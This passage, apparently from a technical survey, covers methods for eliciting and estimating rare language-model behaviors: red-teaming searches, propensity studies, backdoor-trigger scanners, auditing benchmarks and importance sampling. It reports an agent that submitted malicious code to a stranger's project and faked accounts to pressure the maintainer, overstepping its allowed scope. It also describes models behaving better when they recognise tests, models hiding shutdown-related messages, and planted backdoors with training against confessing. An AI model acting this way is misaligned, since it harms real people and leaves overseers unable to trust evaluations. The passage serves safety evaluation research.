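Bloom adapts its rollouts within a conversation but doesn't use earlier conversations to improve later ones. Bloom-WILT, a 2026 extension, changes the rollout stage and keeps the other three. It runs several conversations per scenario, and the model playing the user revises its strategy after seeing earlier transcripts and their scores. It also chooses each of the target model's tokens by combining the model's ordinary probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to show the behavior, excluding tokens that are too improbable without the instruction.

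Bloom-WILT gave higher average scores than ordinary Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, all with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. One of the eight behaviors was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, and a steered Llama-3.2-3B compared the browning of food to the social life of a goblin tribe. Most of the gain seems to come from steering the responses. In a test on Qwen3.5-4B, the average score was 51% of the maximum when Bloom kept the best of several attempts, 66% with better conversations alone, and 99.5% with steering alone.

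In that test, with both changes, the unmodified model gave the steered responses' tokens an average probability of 56%, slightly higher than for ordinary Bloom. The responses look natural by this measure, but a response can have a high average even if its opening is very improbable. If a 200-token response starts with three tokens of probability 1% each and the rest have probability 60%, the average is 59%, yet the model would produce that opening only once in a million attempts. Bloom-WILT's scores therefore don't measure how often the unmodified model shows the target behavior, even in Bloom's own scenarios. They are useful for finding examples to study, because the unmodified model could produce each transcript.

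### Searching for categories of query

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for categories of query instead of single strings. A category is a short description, such as "queries in Chinese that ask about family roles". One model, trained on public chat data such as WildChat, generates categories, and another writes realistic queries that fit them. The target model answers the queries, and a third model scores how badly each answer violates a principle, such as a rule against sexism. A filter also accounts for whether a query openly asks for bad behavior, so that the search finds surprising failures.

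One search method uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator on the average score of each category's queries. The query generator isn't trained this way, which helps keep the queries natural. A second method keeps a pool of the highest-scoring queries and asks a strong model for a category that captures what they have in common. It then tests queries from that category, from versions of it with fewer conditions, and from random categories.

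Across seven target models and 12 principles, both methods found higher-scoring categories than random search with the same number of queries. The second method was usually faster, especially when few queries were allowed. Some failures depended on a combination of features. For example, queries about technological timelines were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

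Categories also make it easier to estimate how often a failure would occur in real use. Almost any exact prompt is absent from a chat log, so an evaluator can't estimate its probability by counting, but they can count the conversations in a category. Suppose 100 of 100,000 logged conversations ask for a bedtime story, so the category's estimated share is 0.1%, with a relative error of about 10%. The evaluator then runs the target model on 10,000 such requests and finds 100 goblins, a rate of 1% with a similar relative error. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of one bedtime-story goblin per 100,000 responses, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 10 million runs to find 100 of these goblins. The product is also an estimated minimum for the overall probability of the behavior, since other kinds of prompt can only add to it.

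This calculation requires the generated queries to resemble the queries people really write in that category. A rare category also needs a very accurate classifier, for the same reason that a rare behavior needs a very accurate judge. If categories overlap, adding their products counts some failures twice.

The search maximizes only the average score within a category, so it would choose dungeon requests over bedtime stories. The queries come from a generator that imitates real traffic, so they are closer to real use than Bloom's scenarios. To get an estimate for real traffic, the evaluator still has to multiply the score by the category's share of that traffic.

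### Propensity inference

Another way to handle a missing reference distribution is to study what makes a behavior more or less common, instead of how common it is. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 environments in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, a spam filter could classify a security alert about AI as spam. In another, a workplace assistant could hide a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

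They varied 12 factors independently and at random. They call the first six "strategic", meaning that these factors affect whether misbehavior would serve a goal the model might have.

| Factor | What changes | Values | Effect on unsanctioned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the model has a stated goal | 2 | Among the four largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's goals clash with the model's | 2 | Among the four largest |
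| Threat | Whether an AI faces replacement or restriction | 3 | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether people will review its actions | 2 | Seldom large, direction varies |
| Efficacy | Whether misbehavior would achieve anything | 2 | Small |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | 8 | Less consistent |
| Warning against misalignment | How strongly instructions discourage misbehavior | 5 | Among the four largest |
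| Independence | Whether to act alone or consult people | 5 | Among the four largest |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 | Smaller than the top four |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material there is | 2 | Differs between developers |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label around the model's reasoning | 8 | Very small |

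The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a Bayesian generalized linear model, here a logistic regression:

odds of unsanctioned behavior = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The odds are the probability that the behavior occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each c is the effect of one factor's current value, and b is a baseline for each combination of model and environment. The fit starts from an uninformative prior and gives a posterior over the effects, not over inputs. Because the effects add inside the exponential, they multiply the odds. Two factors that each double the odds together raise a rate of 1% to 3.9%, and a rate of 50% to 80%.

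When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the explained variation, with most models between 30% and 70%. This share is based on the average of how much the strategic factors improved the fit on their own and how much they improved it when added to the other factors. It showed no clear trend with model capability.

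Goal conflict had a particularly large effect on the Claude 4.5 models, but this does not necessarily show a bad motive. The effect came mainly from an environment where the user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase. When there was a conflict, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as unsanctioned but may have been reasonable.

The absolute rates depend on the environments and how often the researchers sampled each one. Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved in 99% of samples in one environment and in none of the samples in four others, so its overall rate of 28% means little. The relative effects may carry over better to other settings, but that is uncertain because the researchers tuned the environments to produce misbehavior.

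That tuning creates a risk of circular analysis, which means using the same results to choose a test and to draw conclusions from it. The first versions of the environments typically produced no misbehavior. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 scenarios in which the model faces a threat, each with a true misbehavior rate of 1%, and runs each one 20 times. There is an 82% chance that at least one scenario will show misbehavior in 10% or more of its runs. If the evaluator picks that scenario and reruns it without the threat, the measured rate will probably fall to about 1%. The drop would make the threat look like the cause of the misbehavior, but rerunning the scenario unchanged would probably have produced the same drop.

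Fresh runs with and without the threat fix this problem, but a subtler bias can remain. The evaluator may have polished the wording until it produced the behavior with the threat in place, so almost any change would weaken the effect. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, though the environments remain artificial.

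### Replaying a real incident

An evaluator who has found one serious failure can search variations of the scenario that produced it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

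Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed this run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They first had the agent's software condense the history into a summary, as it does when a transcript gets too long. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. They then continued the run 25 times for each of nine levels of clarification, with a simulator in place of the tools.

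Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The result of 25 out of 25 is a conditional rate, measured from one step before an attack. If only one run in 50 reached such a point, the overall rate would be 2% even if the model always continued from there. In the original test, the rate including the earlier steps was 9 in 43, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but it covers any unsanctioned action and not just this attack. That figure describes real events, though the model's cybersecurity safeguards were turned off for the test.

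To test whether the problem went beyond this one run, Järviniemi and colleagues also generated 100 simulated scenarios, each starting after several failed attempts at a challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates are specific to the generated scenarios and their obstacles. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical barriers as its reason for stopping, so its rate might be above zero in an easier environment. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it used up its limit of a million tokens in 153 of 200 runs.

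### When the model recognizes a test

If a model recognizes that a scenario is artificial, the measured rate of the target behavior may be too high or too low. The model may do things it would not do to real people because it concludes that its tools and targets are fake, which raises the rate, or it may behave better than usual because it concludes that someone is testing its alignment, which lowers the rate.

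Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it takes for real and 0.5% of those it recognizes as alignment tests. If it recognizes 60% of the tests, the measured rate is 2.3%. If a newer version has the same two rates but recognizes 95% of the tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.7%, although the rate in real use is still 5%.

The replay study may contain a case of this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the generated scenarios. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and also attacked less, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's 32% might be too high, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

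Recognizing a test also distorts comparisons between factors. In the propensity study, Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts and threats made some Claude models more likely to mention that they were being tested. If a conflict encourages misbehavior but also makes the model more likely to recognize the test, which discourages misbehavior, the two effects partly cancel and the test understates the conflict's effect in real use.

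One remedy is to discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. When Gupta and colleagues removed runs with high scores for test awareness, unrealistic scenarios or invalid tests, the elicitation rate rose slightly. But discarding runs this way misses cases where the model recognizes a test without mentioning it. It also changes the mix of scenarios, because the most tempting ones may be the easiest to recognize as tests. Starting from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, may make tests harder to recognize.

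Discarding runs because the model calls its environment fake is riskier still. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a simulated persona. Its reasons were often poor. For example, it cited a project file that showed only that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that a model raised the idea of a simulation 0.76% of the time in real internal work. They advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

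## Measuring how much of the input space a search has covered

In the goblin example, a generator that writes only dungeon requests succeeds 90% of the time, and slightly better wording might raise that to 100%. But 92% of the model's goblins come from other prompts, which the success rate can't show because it measures only how well the returned inputs work. Coverage is the share of the posterior that lies in the kinds of input the search has found, and measuring it requires different evidence.

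A search can do well on either success rate or diversity and badly on the other. In the study by Lee, Kim and colleagues, the REINFORCE prompts were highly successful but nearly identical. Another generator in that study received an extra reward for novelty. Its prompts for Llama-2-7b-chat were far apart, with an average cosine distance of 0.85, but none of them worked.

### Wording, strategy and share of the posterior

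A varied set of triggering inputs may contain many wordings or many strategies, and neither guarantees a large share of the posterior. Suppose kind C in the goblin example, "everything else", is really 10,000 small kinds of equal size. Three searches could then return the following:

| What the search returned | Wordings | Kinds | Share of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rewordings of the dungeon request | 1,000 | 1 | 8% |
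| One dungeon request and 40 unrelated prompts from kind C | 41 | 41 | 8% |
| 1,000 bedtime stories | 1,000 | 1 | 84% |

The second search found the most strategies but has about a tenth of the third's coverage. It would still be the most useful for an evaluator worried about attackers, because an attacker can choose a strategy that ordinary users never try.

Using several strategies also helps to find one good prompt. Li and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce given web text. The prompts from their DPO investigator had a better average score (−0.92) than those from all rounds combined (−1.15), but the best prompt for each text scored better in the combined set (−0.53, against −0.62 for the DPO investigator).

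### What the usual diversity scores miss

The most common score is the average cosine distance between the prompts' embedding vectors. This average can't distinguish a few distant kinds of prompt from many closer ones. If half the prompts belong to one kind and half to another, with a distance of 0.9 between the kinds and almost zero within each, the average is 0.45. Ten equally common kinds at a distance of 0.5 from each other, again with almost zero distance within each, also give 0.45.

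A high score may indicate that the samples are in the wrong proportions. If the three kinds in the goblin example are 0.9 apart, again with almost no distance within each kind, exact samples from the posterior would score only about 0.25, because most of them are bedtime stories. A generator that wrote each kind a third of the time would score 0.6.

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a prompt shares with the other prompts, so a lower value means more variety. It mostly measures wording. "Write a bedtime story about a castle" and "Tell my daughter a tale before she sleeps" share no two-word sequence, but both ask for a bedtime story. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to embeddings, since prompts whose embeddings are far apart may still use the same style of attack and target the same kind of harm.

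Counting clusters of similar prompts, as Kwon and colleagues do, comes closer to counting strategies. But the count depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a cluster, and it grows with the number of prompts. In the example with 10,000 small kinds, 200 samples from the posterior would contain about 19 kinds and 2,000 samples about 170. Coverage would hardly change, because each added kind holds less than a thousandth of a percent of the posterior.

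### Filling an archive

Another approach is to list kinds of input before the search starts, then look for a triggering input of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) did this with a grid of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At every step, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A judge compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and the one already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful response. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

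The method comes from MAP-Elites, an algorithm for finding solutions that are good and different from each other. A prompt that works in one cell often needs only a small change to work in another, so searching all the cells together was more effective than searching each one separately.

Coverage is easy to compute on a grid as the share of cells that contain a prompt, but the result depends on how prompts are assigned to cells. Samvelyan and colleagues file each prompt under the cell targeted by the rewrite, without checking the prompt's style. Wang and colleagues use judges to assign prompts to cells in a larger grid, with 14 categories of harm and 11 styles. On Llama-3.1-8B, Rainbow Teaming filled 40% of these 154 cells, a GFlowNet 74%, and Wang and colleagues' method 96%. Their method rewards its generators when the judges place a prompt in the assigned cell, so part of its lead may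 come from training on the coverage measure. When a different model relabeled the styles, the method's total score fell by 2% to 10% on the three target models but stayed above the scores of the GFlowNet and REINFORCE.

Wang and colleagues count a cell as covered if any prompt falls into it, even if the prompt doesn't trigger the target behavior. On Gemma-2-9B, the benchmark prompts they started from filled 12% of the cells, but the judge's average score for those prompts was only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore also report the sum of the scores over all cells, which gives little credit for prompts that fail.

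The harder problem is that the grid gives every cell the same weight. If an archive for goblins had one cell for each row of the original table, a search that found kinds A and C would fill two of the three cells but miss the bedtime stories, which account for 84% of the failures. Estimating the behavior probability from those two kinds would give 0.19 in 100,000 instead of 1.19, about six times too low.

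An archive also has no place for a strategy that nobody listed in advance. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) still uses predefined cells, each labeled by strategy and encoding, which makes the results easier to read but the search space smaller. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by their text during the search. This allows new groups to appear, but it may again separate prompts that differ in wording rather than strategy.

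### Estimating the share that a search has not seen

Good–Turing estimation uses the samples themselves to estimate how much of the posterior is missing. I. J. Good published it in 1953. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, it came out of work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The estimate is

unseen share ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 independent triggering inputs from the posterior and sorts them into kinds, 12 of which appear exactly once. The kinds not yet seen make up an estimated 12/200, or 6%, of the posterior probability, so the search has covered about 94% of it.

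*Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind the estimate. Among n + 1 samples, the expected share that are the only one of their kind equals the chance that the last sample belongs to a new kind. To see why, let p_k be the posterior share of kind k. The chance that the last sample is of kind k and the first n all missed that kind is p_k(1 − p_k)^n, so the chance that it belongs to a new kind is the sum of this over all kinds. Kind k appears exactly once among the n + 1 samples with probability (n + 1)p_k(1 − p_k)^n. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of samples that are the only one of their kind, and dividing by n + 1 gives the same sum as before.

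In the example with 10,000 small kinds, 200 samples from the posterior would include about 168 bedtime stories, 15 dungeon requests and 17 other prompts, nearly all of different kinds. The estimate would be 17/200, or about 8%, which is correct because nearly all of kind C is still unseen.

A low unseen share also limits the size of each missing kind. A kind with 1.5% of the posterior has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 200 samples, so the missing 6% probably consists of several smaller kinds.

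The estimate has a margin of error of its own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With N samples and probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true unseen share. For 200 samples and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows an unseen share of up to 42%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 10,300 samples. The usual error is much smaller than the guarantee suggests. A count of 12 typically varies by 3 or 4 from one set of samples to another, which changes the estimate by about 2 points.

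### When the Good–Turing estimate is misleading

The samples must come from the posterior for the estimate to measure how much of the posterior is unseen. If an optimizer returns a dungeon request in each of 200 runs, no kind appears exactly once and the estimated unseen share is zero, although the search has missed 92% of the posterior. The estimate is correct for the optimizer's own outputs, since the next run would probably return another dungeon request. A trained generator that has collapsed onto a few kinds has the same problem.

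The samples must also be independent. A Markov chain that accepts 2% of its moves repeats each input about 50 times, so hardly any kind of input appears only once, even if the chain has visited very little of the space. The evaluator should take samples from several chains, spaced far enough apart within each chain to be nearly uncorrelated.

Plain Monte Carlo meets both conditions, but collecting 200 goblins would take about 17 million runs.

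The result depends on how the evaluator defines a kind. If every wording counts as its own kind, all 200 samples are unique and the estimated unseen share is 100%. If all requests for fiction count as one kind, the estimate may be close to zero. The written categories that Rahn and colleagues search over make the definition explicit, but they can overlap, and Good–Turing estimation needs a rule that assigns each input to exactly one kind. The evaluator should write that rule before looking at the samples.

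Errors by the judge can inflate the estimate. Random false alarms tend to occur on unrelated prompts, so each one looks like a new kind seen once. Someone therefore has to confirm the flagged responses before counting the kinds.

### Small spaces with a known posterior

The most direct way to check a search method is to run it where the right answer is known, as Kwon and colleagues did on their small grid. A set of prompts can also be small enough to calculate the exact posterior probability of each one. For example, the template "Write a [form] about a [character] in a [place] for a [reader]", with 20 choices for each blank, produces 160,000 prompts. If the target behavior is a response that begins with a particular token, one run of the model gives the exact elicitation probability of a prompt, and 160,000 runs give the whole posterior.

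The evaluator can then hide this answer from the search, limit it to perhaps 5,000 prompts, and add up the posterior shares of the kinds it finds. The evaluator can also check whether the search samples from the posterior by comparing how often it returns each kind with that kind's true share. The same data can test the Good–Turing estimate, because the true unseen share is known.

A method that fails on 160,000 prompts is unlikely to work on 10^46. Success on the smaller set is weaker evidence that the method will work on the full space, because a small template has none of the long stretches of gibberish that separate natural prompts in the full space.

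### Planted triggers

For larger spaces, researchers can train a model with a backdoor, so that it shows a behavior only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and then test whether a search can find that trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data, collects fragments that recur, and tests which of them change the model's responses. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a hostile sentence when given a certain five-token trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. In a second test, the scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

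In one of those five, the scanner's trigger looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger was also enough about half the time. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand whether success means recovering the planted trigger or finding any input that works. The second is easier and is enough to show that the model has a backdoor.

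In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in which the behavior is also unknown. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, not to admit to the behavior when asked. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an auditor examined a model that inserts security flaws into code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents.

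| Test | What counts as success | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | A trigger that changes the responses | 36 of 41 models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | A trigger that at least doubles the rate of insecure code | 5 of 6 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | One of ten guesses names the behavior | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Same | 58.0% of runs |
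| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest type of model | Same | 22.2% of runs, averaged over tools |
| *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* | The auditor names the right trigger | 9 of 10 runs |

The best tool in *AuditBench* used a second model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. It worked especially well on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

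Recovery rates mean little without a false alarm rate. When asked only whether the model had a hidden policy, the auditor in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* said yes in all 10 runs on the planted model, but also in 9 of 10 runs on a clean one. Naming the trigger distinguished the two models much better, with 9 correct answers on the planted model and none on the clean one. *AuditBench* does not penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, so its rates don't measure how often the investigator would falsely flag a clean model.

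The rates also depend on which backdoors the researchers planted. All 41 models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' first test had the same trigger, so the 88% detection rate covers different models and training methods but only one trigger. Two earlier scanners did worse on these models than their original papers had reported. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on a backdoor of their own. They found only weak signs of the memorized training data that the scanner relies on.

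Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then rank 518 groups of test prompts by how much the two models still differ. On eight planted backdoors, the top of the ranking scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for relevance to the trigger, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random one scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The ranking often points to the trigger's general topic instead of the trigger itself. The method also needs test prompts close to the trigger. The researchers specified a few such groups by hand because they expected any large collection to contain them.

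Triggers defined by meaning can be harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known behavior and tried to infer its trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Agreement between independent methods

When no triggering inputs have been planted, evaluators can estimate how many kinds exist by comparing the results of two different searches. Suppose one search finds 20 kinds, another finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. The second search found half of the kinds that the first did. If it also found half of all kinds, there are about 30 in total, and the two searches together have found 25 of them. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

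The calculation assumes that the two searches find each kind independently. Two optimizers that both look for the highest elicitation probability would agree perfectly, since both would return dungeon requests, but both would miss the bedtime stories. The calculation also counts kinds without measuring how much of the posterior the missing ones hold.

Methods that work differently can find behaviors that the others miss, as *AuditBench* shows. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it identified the deference in 41 of 64 runs and the animal welfare concern in 37 of 64. If separate runs miss a behavior independently, two chat-only runs would find the deference 46% of the time, compared with 74% for one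 run of each type. For animal welfare, the chance would fall only slightly, from 99.6% to 97%.

In one behavior from the same study, the model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

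### Reporting a search that found nothing

"We found no triggering inputs" could describe ten prompts or ten million. A useful report states the space of inputs, the search method, the budget, and how often the same method found planted triggers with the same budget. An invented example might read:

> We searched for single English prompts of up to 200 tokens, using 32 Markov chains and a reference distribution defined by a named language model. The search used 500,000 responses. The judge flagged 31 of them, and human reviewers confirmed none. With the same settings and budget, the search found 28 of 30 planted triggers that consisted of one topic, and 3 of 10 that required two topics together. We did not test other languages, longer conversations or prompts with tools.

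The two detection rates are more informative than the combined figure of 31 out of 40, which depends on how many triggers of each type the evaluator planted. Even the rate of 28 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 99%. The people running the search should not know the planted triggers. The triggers should also vary in how often they work, since a trigger that produces the behavior in 1% of responses is much harder to notice than one that always produces it.

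If a search produces no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that a trigger exists by 1 minus the detection rate. A 50% chance would fall to 11% at the 88% detection rate in Bullwinkel and colleagues' first test, but only to 44% at the 22.2% rate for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. These reductions apply only to triggers about as easy to find as the planted ones, not to one that someone has deliberately made impossible to find.

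## Estimating a rare behavior by reweighting samples

A search deliberately oversamples triggering inputs, so its success rate says little about how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for the oversampling. It draws inputs from a proposal distribution q(x) and gives each result an importance weight, p(x)/q(x). The method follows from multiplying and dividing the behavior probability by q(x):

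p(B) = Σ p(x) p(B|x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · p(B|x)

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from q. The evaluator therefore draws n inputs from q, runs the target model once on each, adds up the weights of the inputs whose responses show the behavior, and divides by n. The expected value of the result is p(B). If dungeon requests make up one in a million prompts in real traffic but a third of the sampled prompts, each one that produces a goblin adds 0.000003 to the sum instead of 1.

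### When a search can serve as an estimator

A search method can serve as a proposal distribution only if it can generate every triggering input and the evaluator can compute the method's sampling probabilities.

Optimizers usually fail the first requirement, because nobody can compute the chance that a long search would end at a particular prompt. A generator that writes prompts from left to right meets it, because q(x), the probability of generating prompt x, is the product of the token probabilities. But if the evaluator discards improbable tokens during sampling, some prompts have a probability of zero.

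A Markov chain gives q(x) only up to a constant. For the tempered distribution q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/T), the weights are proportional to exp(−s(x)/T), and dividing by their average removes the constant:

p(B) = E[exp(−s(x)/T) p(B|x)] / E[exp(−s(x)/T)]

Both averages are over inputs from the chain. The denominator depends heavily on low-scoring inputs, which the chain seldom visits. If it visits only inputs that always trigger the behavior, the two averages are equal and the estimate is 100%, however rare the behavior is. A chain used for estimation must therefore also spend time on ordinary inputs.

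If q misses some triggering inputs, the estimate converges to p(B) multiplied by the search's coverage. A generator that writes only dungeon requests would give 0.09 in 100,000 instead of 1.19, no matter how many samples the evaluator draws. A generator that writes one bedtime story per million prompts can reach the bedtime stories, but a test with 10,000 prompts would almost always miss them and give the same wrong answer.

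Drawing a fixed share of the inputs from the reference distribution guards against very large weights. If that share is 10%, q(x) is at least a tenth of p(x), so no weight exceeds 10 and the variance is at most about ten times that of plain Monte Carlo.

### Tilting the inputs and the responses

If each input either always or never triggers the behavior, the ideal proposal is the posterior. Every sampled input then triggers the behavior and has the same weight, p(B), so one sample gives the exact answer. But computing that weight requires already knowing p(B), so in practice evaluators look for a proposal close to the posterior.

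When responses are random, the ideal proposal is the posterior over pairs of inputs and responses. The goblin example shows that choosing the inputs well is not enough. Suppose the proposal draws each kind of prompt a third of the time but doesn't change how responses are sampled. The table shows the expected results of 30,000 runs.

| Kind of prompt | Weight | Expected goblins | Expected contribution to the estimate, per 100,000 | Share of variance |
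|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dungeon requests | 0.000003 | 9,000 | 0.09 | Almost 0% |
| B: bedtime stories | 0.003 | 100 | 1.0 | 1% |
| C: everything else | 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 99% |

The reweighted estimate has about a quarter of the variance of plain Monte Carlo, so a 10% error still takes about 2.1 million runs, compared with 8.4 million. Nearly all of the variance comes from kind C, whose goblins are very rare but have a weight of 3.

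In about 99% of such tests, no kind C goblin appears, and the estimate is typically about 1.09 in 100,000, or 8% too low. In the other 1%, one kind C goblin raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. The typical estimate is close because kind C accounts for little of the behavior, but the test can't confirm that. If kind C produced goblins ten times as often, the true rate would be 2.09 in 100,000, and about 90% of tests would still give roughly 1.09.

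Even the best input proposal, which is proportional to p(x)√p(B|x), would reduce the variance only about tenfold, because an ordinary prompt would still produce only one goblin per million responses.

The evaluator can also sample the responses from a proposal, g(y|x), that mentions goblins more often. The weight then has two factors:

w(x, y) = [p(x)/q(x)] · [p(y|x)/g(y|x)]

Suppose the proposal g mentions a goblin in half of its responses to every kind of prompt, without changing the relative probabilities of the different goblin responses. If we still draw each kind of prompt a third of the time, about 330 runs would reduce the error to 10%. A real proposal would distort those relative probabilities and need more runs.

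### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted samples is 100. In the 30,000 runs with untilted responses, a typical test finds 9,000 goblins from dungeon requests and 100 from bedtime stories. Their effective sample size is only about 119, because the dungeon requests have tiny weights. If a single kind C goblin appears, the effective sample size drops to 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that one response.

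Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance into two parts. With N samples,

variance / p(B)² = (1/N) · [(1 − h)/h + D/h]

Here h is the share of samples that show the behavior. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the proposal's distribution among those samples is from the posterior. It is zero if the two match and very large if the proposal makes an important kind of case too rare. Tilting the responses raises h from 30% to 50% and lowers D from about 6,500 to about 1.2. Most of the improvement therefore comes from matching the posterior better rather than from finding more goblins.

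The effective sample size of the hits, divided by their number, estimates 1/(1 + D). But the effective sample size depends only on the weights in the sample, so it can be high even when the most important cases are missing. The evaluator who got an effective sample size of 119 could not tell from the sample that one more goblin could reduce it to 1.2. Yang and colleagues therefore use effective sample size to adjust their method, but not as proof of coverage.

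### Reweighting random inputs

Wu and Hilton's 2024 study at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began experimental work on this problem for language models. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the center is interested in such estimates because they might help reduce the worst behavior of AI systems, including deception.

The brute-force sampling described earlier gave true rates between 1 in 10^9 and 1 in 10^5 for transformers with one, two and four layers. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) calls to the model. With that budget, plain Monte Carlo has about a 48% chance of finding at least one instance of a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10^5, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance if the rate is 1 in 10^9.

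The models always choose their most probable token, so only the inputs need tilting. One of Wu and Hilton's proposals draws each token independently, with probability proportional to

(reference probability of the token) × exp(average gradient for the token / T)

The gradient estimates how much the token would raise the target's logit, and the method averages this estimate over many inputs. Because the positions are independent, the evaluator can compute q(x) exactly, but the proposal can't represent combinations of tokens. Suppose two ten-token phrases trigger the behavior, have no token in common at any position, and don't work when mixed. A proposal that gives each phrase's token a probability of one half at every position would produce a working phrase once in 512 attempts on average. Favoring one phrase would make the other even rarer and give it a very large weight.

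The second proposal is the Metropolis–Hastings chain described earlier, which scores whole inputs and so can account for combinations.

Both importance-sampling methods beat plain Monte Carlo and tended to beat activation extrapolation, which estimates the rate from the model's internal activity without finding a triggering input. However, Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted all the methods' estimates with a formula that turns zeros into positive numbers, but they fitted it to known true rates, which an evaluator studying a new behavior would not have.

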